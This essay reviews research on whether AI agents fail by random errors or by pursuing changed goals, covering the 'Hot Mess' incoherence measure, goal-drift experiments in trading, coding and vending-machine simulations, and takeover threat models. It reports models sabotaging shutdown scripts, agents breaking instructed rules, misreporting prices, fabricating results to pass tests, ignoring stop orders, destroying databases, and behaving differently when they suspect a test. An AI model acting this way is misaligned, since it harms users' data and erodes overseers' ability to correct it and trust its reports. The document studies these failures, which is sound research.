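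The first version of the post also overstated its case by claiming that almost every experiment showed coherence increasing with size. The author withdrew this claim after a commenter pointed out several results without a clear trend.

### Imitating an optimiser

The clearest effect of model size came from very small models that the researchers trained themselves. A hand-written program moved a point through four-dimensional space towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function, taking steps of a fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of these paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position. Each model then had to produce paths of 2,048 steps on its own, starting each step from where its last one had ended.

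Error incoherence rose with every step for models of all sizes. The smaller models eventually lost the right path and got stuck, which kept their variance down. Larger models ended up closer to the target, and increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

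The forum post objects that the small models' bias came from inability, not from pursuing another objective. A commenter replied that the result is still some evidence that models learn the target first. Both points seem fair, but a model that gets stuck far from the target may have learned the right objective and lack the precision to get there. Bias measured at the end can't distinguish this from having learned the wrong objective.

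The variance in this experiment also has a different source. The models always chose their most likely next token, so they would repeat the same journey from the same starting point. The variation must have come from the 4,096 different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from giving a model the same question repeatedly.

### A second look at the same data

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the raw data in October 2026. They found that when each sample is a single letter, as in the tests of model size, and the right answer is the most common one, the logarithmic measure counts practically all of the error as variance. They used the original researchers' code to calculate the score for some invented sets of nine answers.

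| Nine answers to one question (A is right) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 100% |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 99.7% |
| A, B and C three times each | 94% |
| A once, B eight times | 12.5% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, higher than a model that answers at random.

For a whole test, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the question, divided by the number that are wrong. To see how this can mislead, suppose a small and a large model each answer ten questions ten times. The small model gets four questions right every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to another four, and gets the last two right six times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 8 times and is wrong 48 times, for a score of 17%. The large model gets seven questions right every time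 and one wrong every time, and it gets the last two right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer only 4 times, but it is wrong only 14 times, so its score rises to 29%. The large model is more consistent and more accurate, yet it has the higher error-incoherence. (The version based on squared distances also rises, from 10% to 23%.)

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same answers:

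- the entropy of the answers, which is higher the more evenly they are spread over the options;
- how often two answers to the same question disagree;
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one;
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore answered more consistently, including on hard questions.

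This doesn't make the original numbers wrong. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the make-up of the remaining errors, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to retry a failed task. They also noted that a model's error-incoherence could go up while it made fewer errors. But their numbers don't support the broader statement that larger models behave less consistently.

The finding about reasoning length is more reliable than the one about model size. Graham and colleagues re-measured only the effect of model size, and the property they identified raises the score when accuracy improves. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning and similar in the two halves of the median split, so higher accuracy can't explain either result.

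### What the word "incoherent" suggests

Much of the dispute is about the name. The forum post gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which would have close to the maximum error-incoherence but hardly ever do anything wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent by the same measure. In ordinary English, an agent is incoherent if its actions don't fit together, and neither example matches that meaning.

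Another commenter pointed out that good players of some games have to vary their moves so that opponents can't predict them. Someone who scored each move against a single correct one would count this skill as random error. Variation is harmless in many other tasks, such as writing a story.

One of the paper's researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and would revise the work. They proposed a more precise name, "cross-sample error-consistency", and listed two other things people might mean by coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The experiments measured neither. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

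Hägele and colleagues have since changed their blog post to use the term "error incoherence". They revised the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent, and they describe the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. They call the effect of task length their most robust finding. They also added a paragraph on limitations, which explains that the method needs clearly defined targets, such as the right answer or a set of software tests, so it provides little evidence about open-ended goals. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for the ICLR 2026 conference also uses the new term but keeps the sentence about larger models being more incoherent in several settings.

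Answers can also vary for innocent reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a model with no preference between the options, both of which Graham and colleagues discuss. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their task, but this resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Claude Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected might similarly reflect an ambiguous question or the lack of a settled view.

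To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is all right to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the replies into positions that one person could not sincerely hold at the same time. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. The test can miss subtler inconsistencies. It also provides little evidence about long chains, because each question needs only one reply and most of the models answered with reasoning off or set low.

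### Running agents again

Several studies of agents have repeated the same tasks without using the Hot Mess measure, and their results differ on whether failures are random or systematic. In the study by Lee described earlier, 22.5% of the combinations of model and task succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Each of the rest either succeeded on every run or failed on every run.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran agents three times on a set of data-processing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied between runs on 7 tasks, compared with 21 or 22 for the other models. The paper concludes that most of Sonnet's remaining failures were deterministic, so retrying would help little. This is the opposite of what one would expect if more capable models always failed more randomly.

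*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents that answer questions with the help of a scientific simulator. In one set-up with GPT-5.1, 59% of the questions changed between right and wrong across reruns, although the overall score varied by only about 5.5 percentage points. The changes were concentrated on questions where the simulator produced a medium amount of output and the agent had to decide which parts to read. The agent got some questions with the largest outputs wrong every time, apparently because they were beyond its ability. Failures in this set-up therefore became more random as the output grew, then more systematic with the largest outputs.

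The results also depend on how hard the questions are. In 8,000 runs described in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took nearly the same sequence of actions each time were right on 82% to 87% of questions, compared with 41% to 65% when the sequence often changed. This pattern reversed on the hardest questions. Of the 61 cases in which an agent behaved consistently on a hard question, 52 ended in an answer that was marked wrong. The paper attributes about 70% of those to the agent confidently settling on a wrong answer.

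GPT-5 always failed at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and had mixed results on another third, which suggests that most of its failures on these tasks are repeatable. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a retry after a failure would succeed only about 17% of the time, so error-incoherence is also about 17%. Hägele and colleagues' finding is about how error-incoherence changes with length, so it could be correct even if most failures on a given set of tasks are systematic.

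Whether a failure counts as systematic also depends on what the researchers compare. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents tended to call the same tools in the same order but with different inputs, and that only consistency in the order predicted success. An agent might also try to repair a program 30 times and break it in a different way each time. If the same software test fails after every attempt, the SWE-bench measure still counts the failures as pure bias.

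## Do agents lose their assigned goal over long runs?

An agent that tries 30 wrong repairs on a program hasn't drifted from its goal, because it is still trying to repair the program. The final task score can't show whether an agent failed at its goal or switched to another one, so researchers have built simulations in which each goal requires visibly different actions.

### The trading experiment

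Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the investments of a fictional firm. The agent was instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing. Each step was a trading quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could buy and sell.

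In one setting, the agent traded for 30 steps under pressure to adopt the other goal. It read news articles about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but nobody directly told it to change its goal. If it gave in, it received articles praising the new strategy. In another setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily in order to reduce emissions later. It had to notice when the fund reached a set size, then switch back to reducing emissions and sell the high-emission stocks.

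The researchers scored drift in two ways, each from 0 to 1:

- Drift through action is the fall in the share of available money that the agent puts into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Money left unspent counts against the agent.
- Drift through inaction applies after the switch. It is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the comparison run.

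When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for drift through action under pressure with the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Stronger instructions, which named profit as the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction, since an instruction to maximise profits does not rule out considering emissions.

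The switching tests always used the stronger instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent, scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens) of pursuing profit. In the hardest tests it sometimes left a few of the old stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, and more through inaction than through action.

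At the end of the runs that combined switching with pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. A trading mistake would not explain those answers, so they strengthen the evidence from GPT-4o mini's purchases that its goal had changed.

### Copying earlier behaviour

Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift occurs because the instructions lose influence as more text separates them from the agent's current decision. They replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, filling the same amount of space. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explained little of it.

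In a second test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. The researchers concluded that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as in self-conditioning, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

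The second test's drift score also has a problem. An agent that copies random strings can't buy any stocks, so it gets the maximum score without adopting another goal. The test shows that agents copy what is in their context, but not that copying changes their goals.

An agent can also appear committed to its goal when it is only copying its first decisions. This works while the goal stays the same but leads the agent to do the wrong thing once the goal changes. That would explain why the agents did worse in the switching tests than under pressure alone.

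### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with seven newer models or model versions. They also changed the score to reflect the agent's current holdings, so that an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting its portfolio. When all the money is invested, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks.

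The newer models showed almost no drift in 30 steps under pressure alone. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and watched the next ten steps.

| Test | Newer models that consistently kept or returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | all seven |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini |
| Takeover after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
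| Takeover after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift they inherited under pressure. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the 32-step test, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

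Menon and colleagues count leaving stocks unsold as goal drift, because the instructions explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget and the same models had corrected their portfolios in other tests. But an agent that states the right goal and buys the right stocks still seems to be pursuing that goal, though incompletely, so leaving stocks unsold is closer to an execution failure.

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original instructions to replace the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The agents that failed this test did so by keeping their first goal after it had been replaced, perhaps because they never noticed the edit.

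The effect of another agent's history depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent had to order a hospital emergency queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones. Meanwhile, patients died and messages urged the agent to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

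These results are from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the test in which agents took over under pressure used the history of a single GPT-4o mini run. They show that an agent can keep to its goal on its own and still continue another agent's drift, but they don't show how often current models do this.

### Coding agents that break a rule

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had each agent complete 12 programming tasks in one codebase while following a rule in its instructions. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, but comments in the code gave security reasons for checking again. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first in all ten runs, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten. When a second model checked the runs for deliberate violations only, the violation rate also rose from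 0% to 100%.

The tasks were in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the rise. The other two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke this rule. The agents were generally more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected either. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, and under pressure it exported personal records without anonymising them.

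Some of the comments were stronger than the hints in the trading experiment. One was presented as a mandatory notice, effective immediately, that followed an audit by outside regulators. A human programmer might also stop following the original rule after reading that, though they would probably ask somebody first. The agents did depart from their instructions, but they may have been judging whose instructions counted.

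Violations also increased in some runs without such comments. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 were instructed to put test passwords directly into the code, but they increasingly failed to do so. The second model detected no sign of planning, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents simply failed to follow the rule.

### Running a vending machine

Business simulations are less controlled, but they last much longer, and the agent can stray from its goal without outside pressure. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper to restock the machine. Each task is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, and the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can save notes and look them up later.

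The same model could run the business well in one run and sell nothing in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it made no sales and ended with $476. o3-mini averaged $907 and also had a run without a sale.

Most breakdowns started when the agent assumed, on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, that the goods had already arrived. When the helper couldn't find them, the agent treated this as a serious fault instead of checking again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the daily fee was still charged, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It was repeatedly told to continue its mission but refused because it believed there was no longer a business to run.

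In that run, the agent's record of the world changed first. The agent then took on a new task, getting help, and finally stopped trying to make a profit. In another Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new site. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall goal, and this second run fits that definition. But an agent looking for a better site is still trying to make money, so its goal hasn't changed in the stricter sense.

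o3-mini's worst run had another fault. After a similar delivery mistake, the agent began writing out its commands as ordinary text, which the software couldn't carry out. It kept announcing that it would move on to the next day, and for about 1,300 messages nothing happened. It was still trying to carry on with the simulation, so this was an execution failure.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

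Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token context window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window did. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one.

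This is good evidence that a full context window is not the only cause, but it is weaker evidence against forgetting. Once the window is full, old messages drop out of it every day, so an agent could lose an important fact weeks later. Averages for each model also don't show what happened in single runs, and three of the nine models stopped selling, on average, within a week after their windows filled up. The best evidence against forgetting is the transcripts, in which agents misread a delivery date that was probably still in the window.

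### Later versions

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, extends the simulation to a full year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the final bank balance counts. The table combines the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

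| Model | Average balance after one year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 tests, every model stopped selling before the end of at least some runs. The simulation now gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain part of the improvement. Results still vary between runs, and the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5's average with a margin of ±$2,094.

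An agent can now score low without having broken down. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) (roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude suspects an exam and comes 12th") reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that bankruptcies and complaints were staged, and placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its beliefs about its situation made it cautious, but that caution doesn't show that it had stopped trying to make money.

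An agent can also misbehave without drifting from its goal. When Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged, it cut the real prices by about a fifth. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Both agents were pursuing their assigned goal, but by means the company presumably would not have wanted.

Agents running real vending machines had the opposite problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. They may have had this preference from training since the first day, in which case they hadn't drifted. A final balance doesn't show whether an agent drifted, and *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

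### Lost goals and lost information

Restating the goal more clearly can help show why an agent seems to drift. Menon and colleagues ran the takeover test with and without a statement that the budget included stocks the agent already held. With the statement, GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently rather than imperfectly, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. GPT-5 mini's apparent drift therefore came largely from an unclear instruction rather than a change of goal.

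Restating the goal can't correct a false belief about the world. The agent that had reported a cybercrime to the FBI repeatedly received the same reminder to continue, without effect. A message that the goods had arrived would have been a better test. Something similar happened by chance in a Gemini 2.0 Flash run. The agent had given up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email had come after its failed attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales, so it had lacked information about the delivery.

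Researchers can also check what the agent could see when it acted. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the agent's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the figure, because otherwise the agent may have misremembered. The same check would help when an agent breaks a rule, since software that shortens the agent's history can delete the rule. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shiyang Chen on safety constraints lost in this way.

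In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tested an agent that played simple video games with software that stored its plan and fed it back at each step. When Arjmandi switched off the storage, the share of steps on which the agent departed from the plan rose from 0% to 100%. The agent didn't start aiming at the wrong objects, though. The software compiled the comparison plan without showing it to the agent, so the departures reflect lost information. The result also rests on two usable runs of one game, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

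Starting an agent with a clean context tests whether its history causes the drift. In the trading experiment, newer models that started fresh kept their goal, but several of the same models drifted after inheriting GPT-4o mini's run. They inherited its portfolio as well as its messages, however. Giving a fresh agent the same portfolio without the messages would show whether the models that drifted had copied a pattern in the messages or just failed to correct the holdings.

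### Gradual or sudden?

Small errors that add up should move an agent away from its goal gradually. Several published curves do rise gradually, but the way researchers calculate them can make a sudden change look gradual.

Arike and colleagues' score for drift through action covers all the purchases so far, so it rises gradually even if the agent's behavior changes completely in a single step. If an agent with the same budget at every step buys only the right stocks for ten steps and only the wrong ones after that, its score is 0.5 at step 20 and 0.67 at step 30. Menon and colleagues' score would also rise gradually, unless the agent sold the stocks it had bought earlier. In their test with edited instructions, however, the models almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly.

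Averaging over runs can also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten coding agents each abandon a rule abruptly, but at different tasks, the average violation rate climbs steadily to 100%. Saebo and colleagues' curves could therefore come from ten gradual changes or ten sudden ones. The pressure on the agents also grew as they read more comments, so even a gradual rise might be a response to more arguments, not a sign that the agent's own errors were building up.

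The vending machine breakdowns usually began suddenly, with one false belief, and then got worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action and cutting the notice it gave from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived in the meantime, as a second check of the storage would have shown.

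## Does compounding error mean incoherent goals or only failed execution?

An agent that threatens an honest supplier may still be trying to run a profitable business. The formula p^n gives the chance that such an agent makes no mistakes, but it doesn't represent the agent's goal. Some researchers nevertheless expect compounding errors to make an advanced AI system less likely to steadily pursue a harmful goal. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the system's goals become incoherent or it only fails to carry them out.

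### Four ways to ruin a migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, a job of 200 steps. The agent has to copy the records in batches, check each batch, move inactive accounts to an archive, switch the website to the new database and then delete the old one. In each of four runs, something goes wrong at step 120.

- In the first run, the agent makes a slip. It means to copy customers 60,001 to 61,000 but types 60,100 as the starting number, which leaves out 99 people.
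- In the second, a copying command times out and the agent notes the batch as finished. It later deletes the old database, which would have been the correct step if the note had been true.
- In the third, the software shortens the agent's history to save space, and the instruction to archive inactive accounts turns into a note to remove them. The agent finds every inactive account, deletes it and checks that none remain.
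- In the fourth, the agent has received several warnings about the cost of storage, and it starts working to lower the bill. It deletes large tables that it knows the company needs.

| Failure | What an observer sees | What the agent does when shown the true record counts and the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in an action | One command that doesn't match the agent's stated intention | Copies the missing customers |
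| False belief about progress | Actions that fit the agent's notes but not the database | Copies the batch again, if the old database still exists |
| Misremembered subgoal | Careful, persistent work on something nobody asked for | Stops deleting accounts |
| Changed goal | Choices that lower the bill at the expense of the migration | Carries on, perhaps less openly |

The first three are execution failures, because the agent is still trying to carry out the migration. The third is the easiest to mistake for a changed goal, since the agent pursues the wrong subgoal competently and works around obstacles to it.

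AI systems acting on false beliefs have already destroyed real databases. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. According to Fortune (2026), the agent erased the live site instead of some duplicates because a setup mistake on a new laptop had confused the software about what was real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* mentions an outdated file describing the site's infrastructure and lists automatic database snapshots among the losses. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes the cause as a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after confusing the live system with the test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly,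 "'The database is destroyed. It's my fault': how an AI reported its mistake").

A case quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog resembles the third run. Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's history and lost the instruction to wait. The agent then deleted old emails in bulk. It also continued after several orders to stop, which the lost instruction doesn't explain. It may not have read those orders in time, or it may have read them and continued, and an observer couldn't tell which from the deletions alone.

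### The same score for different failures

All four migrations end with missing records, so a test that compares the two databases fails them all. An agent that slips in 20% of its runs gets the same score as one that changes its goal in 20%.

Repeating the task doesn't separate incoherent goals from failed execution either. An agent might misread the same timeout message every time, which is a systematic error but not a different goal. Another might adopt a different goal in each run, and its failures would look random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum post discussed earlier, distinguishes a lack of ability from a lack of propensity (the disposition to do what was intended). Either can cause statistical bias.

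*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives an example of systematic failure that seems to come from inability. It tested agents in fully predictable environments, so bad luck could not explain their failures. Agents that chose one step at a time favoured whatever looked best immediately, left the correct path early and rarely returned. Agents made to look ahead and judge whole sequences of actions stayed on the correct path much longer and recovered more often. Better foresight shouldn't restore a goal that an agent has abandoned, so the improvement suggests that these agents had been pursuing the right goal all along.

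Classifying failures by hand helps only if the categories include a change of goal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into seven overlapping categories, such as false assumptions, planning errors and forgotten constraints. One of its examples is an agent that drops the backup before it has finished transferring the data. In more than 3,100 runs, planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. None of the categories is a changed goal, so an annotator would probably have to record the fourth migration as a planning error.

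A passing score can also hide a serious failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of experimental results. The build succeeded, so the run passed. Another agent fabricated a result instead of computing it and also passed. The data loss looks like an accident, but the fabrication is harder to classify, because the agent may have been unable to compute the result or may have learned to aim for a pass by any means that worked.

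Other models cannot yet reliably find the mistake. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Finding out why a run went wrong is harder than finding where. It requires someone to intervene, for example by correcting one belief or restoring one instruction, and then watch what the agent does next.

### The hot mess theory

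In a 2023 essay, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned a common account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In that account, developers build a superintelligent system whose goal differs slightly from what people want, and the system pursues that goal so effectively that it destroys civilisation. In a standard example, an AI told to make paperclips overthrows governments to build more factories.

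Sohl-Dickstein argued that this story assumes the system will be "supercoherent", meaning it will pursue one well-defined goal much more consistently than any person or institution. Clever people often change their minds and undermine their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Some of them listed 60 entities: animals and other organisms, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six others by coherence. Within each category, the judges tended to rank the more intelligent entities as less coherent.

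The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The instructions had explained coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed goal describes an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can score differently on these two measures. A single goal describes a thermostat well because its behaviour is so simple, but describes a person with many interests badly, even if they pursue each one skilfully. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and cautioned that an intelligent animal might seem incoherent only because people can't follow its reasons.

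The essay also considers whether a less coherent agent could still be more effective. It suggests that

effective capability ≈ total capability × the share applied coherently.

If total capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the coherent share falls from 50% to 20%, their product, effective capability, rises from 50 to 200. Incoherence protects people only if the coherent share falls faster than total capability grows. Sohl-Dickstein said that researchers should measure effective capability. The growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish suggests that it has been rising, at least for software.

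Critics of the essay add that a powerful agent doesn't need to be very coherent to harm a weaker one. People kill microbes whenever they clean a sink, even though a microbe's behaviour fits a single goal better than a person's does. National legislatures are often inconsistent, but their laws still bind millions of people. Incoherence would make an AI system safe only if it limited what the system could do, rather than just making its behaviour hard to summarise.

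### Are optimisers rare?

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, later gave a more theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from each state to the next. For an agent, the state includes the text so far and everything the agent's actions have changed. An optimiser is a special kind of dynamical system whose steps keep moving it towards a better score on one fixed objective.

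Almost no dynamical systems are optimisers in this sense. They make up a zero share of all possible systems, just as a line takes up zero area in a square. Hägele and colleagues add in their revised blog post that the number of constraints needed to guarantee steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the state's number of dimensions. Developers therefore have to train a model both to act as an optimiser and to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. It isn't clear which of the two will prove more robust.

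When random errors build up and actions can't be reversed, the researchers expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They also cite their measurements of how errors become more random as runs get longer.

Recent accidents fit this forecast. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire live database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and caused a 30-hour outage. In October, an agent reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show (TechRadar, *AI agent reportedly wipes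 entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*). But the news is a poor sample for this question because it favors failures that are hard to overlook, like a missing database, and a system pursuing a wrong goal might have reason to avoid attention.

### Rare systems that training finds

The rarity argument also applies to abilities that language models already have. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* quotes Claude Opus 4.5's point that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare. Developers train a system rather than choosing one at random from all the possible ones, and training steers it towards the rare ones that are useful.

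Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and replied that it was his point, since nearly every desirable property takes work, including pursuing the right goal. That is a fair reply, but it means the rarity argument adds little. Systems that reliably pursue the intended goal are even rarer than systems that reliably pursue some goal, so counting possible systems can't show that a model will acquire the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing goals. Which comes first depends on what training rewards and how models learn from it.

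The earlier experiment with small models that imitated an optimiser provides little evidence about how a capable model might acquire a different goal. The bias disappeared in larger models, so a lack of ability could explain it.

Error-incoherence can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose the cost-cutting agent deletes one of ten equally large tables, chosen at random, in every run. Each table survives nine runs out of ten on average. If researchers score the runs by which tables survive, the error is 0.1 per table, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so 90% of the error counts as random. If they score the runs by the storage bill instead, every run has the same result, and they can see that the agent pursues the same wrong goal each time.

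An agent that behaves well when it expects a test would be even harder to detect. A complaint in the forum post is that the paper largely ignores such agents. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they fit the framework, because they would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true once they acted, but until then their only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be random.

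### What finishing long tasks requires

Developers want agents that finish long tasks, which requires agents to detect their own mistakes. To detect missing customers, the migration agent needs a stable standard for which customers should be there. If its standard for success changed every few steps, it could not tell a mistake from progress.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), made a similar argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Long plans keep meeting obstacles, so a system that completes them must keep adjusting its actions to reach its target. Soares calls this behaviour wanting, without claiming anything about feelings. By this argument, training a system for long tasks should make it show more of this behaviour.

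Developers now train agents directly to notice deviations and recover from them. *ReflectPO* (2026) does this using runs that branch and end differently, and runs in which an agent keeps returning to the same place. Such training rewards agents for holding on to a goal when something goes wrong, even though it isn't designed to make them pursue harmful goals.

Keeping a goal throughout one task is different from having a lasting goal of one's own. If a user asks an agent to migrate a database today and to restore it tomorrow, a good agent pursues each goal in turn. Critics of Soares argued that people could control such a system by giving it a different instruction, and that the usual fears are about goals that people can't change this way. So training for long tasks weakens the case that future agents will wander aimlessly, but it doesn't show that they will acquire stable goals that nobody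 gave them.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that developers work hard to reduce the total number of errors but don't try to change what kind of errors remain. As models improve, they get closer to doing what their training rewards, but what they do when they still fall short is an open question. If an agent's failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, the remaining failures could be mostly random slips or mostly one repeated mistake.

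This is a good objection to inferring coherent failures from high success rates. But developers can change the mix of errors without trying to, since retries and selection mainly remove the random ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used a small model called Scout to choose among an agent's candidate runs, which raised success on a set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Scout could help only where at least one candidate had succeeded, so the failures left after such selection are likely to be more systematic.

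### When the training goal is wrong

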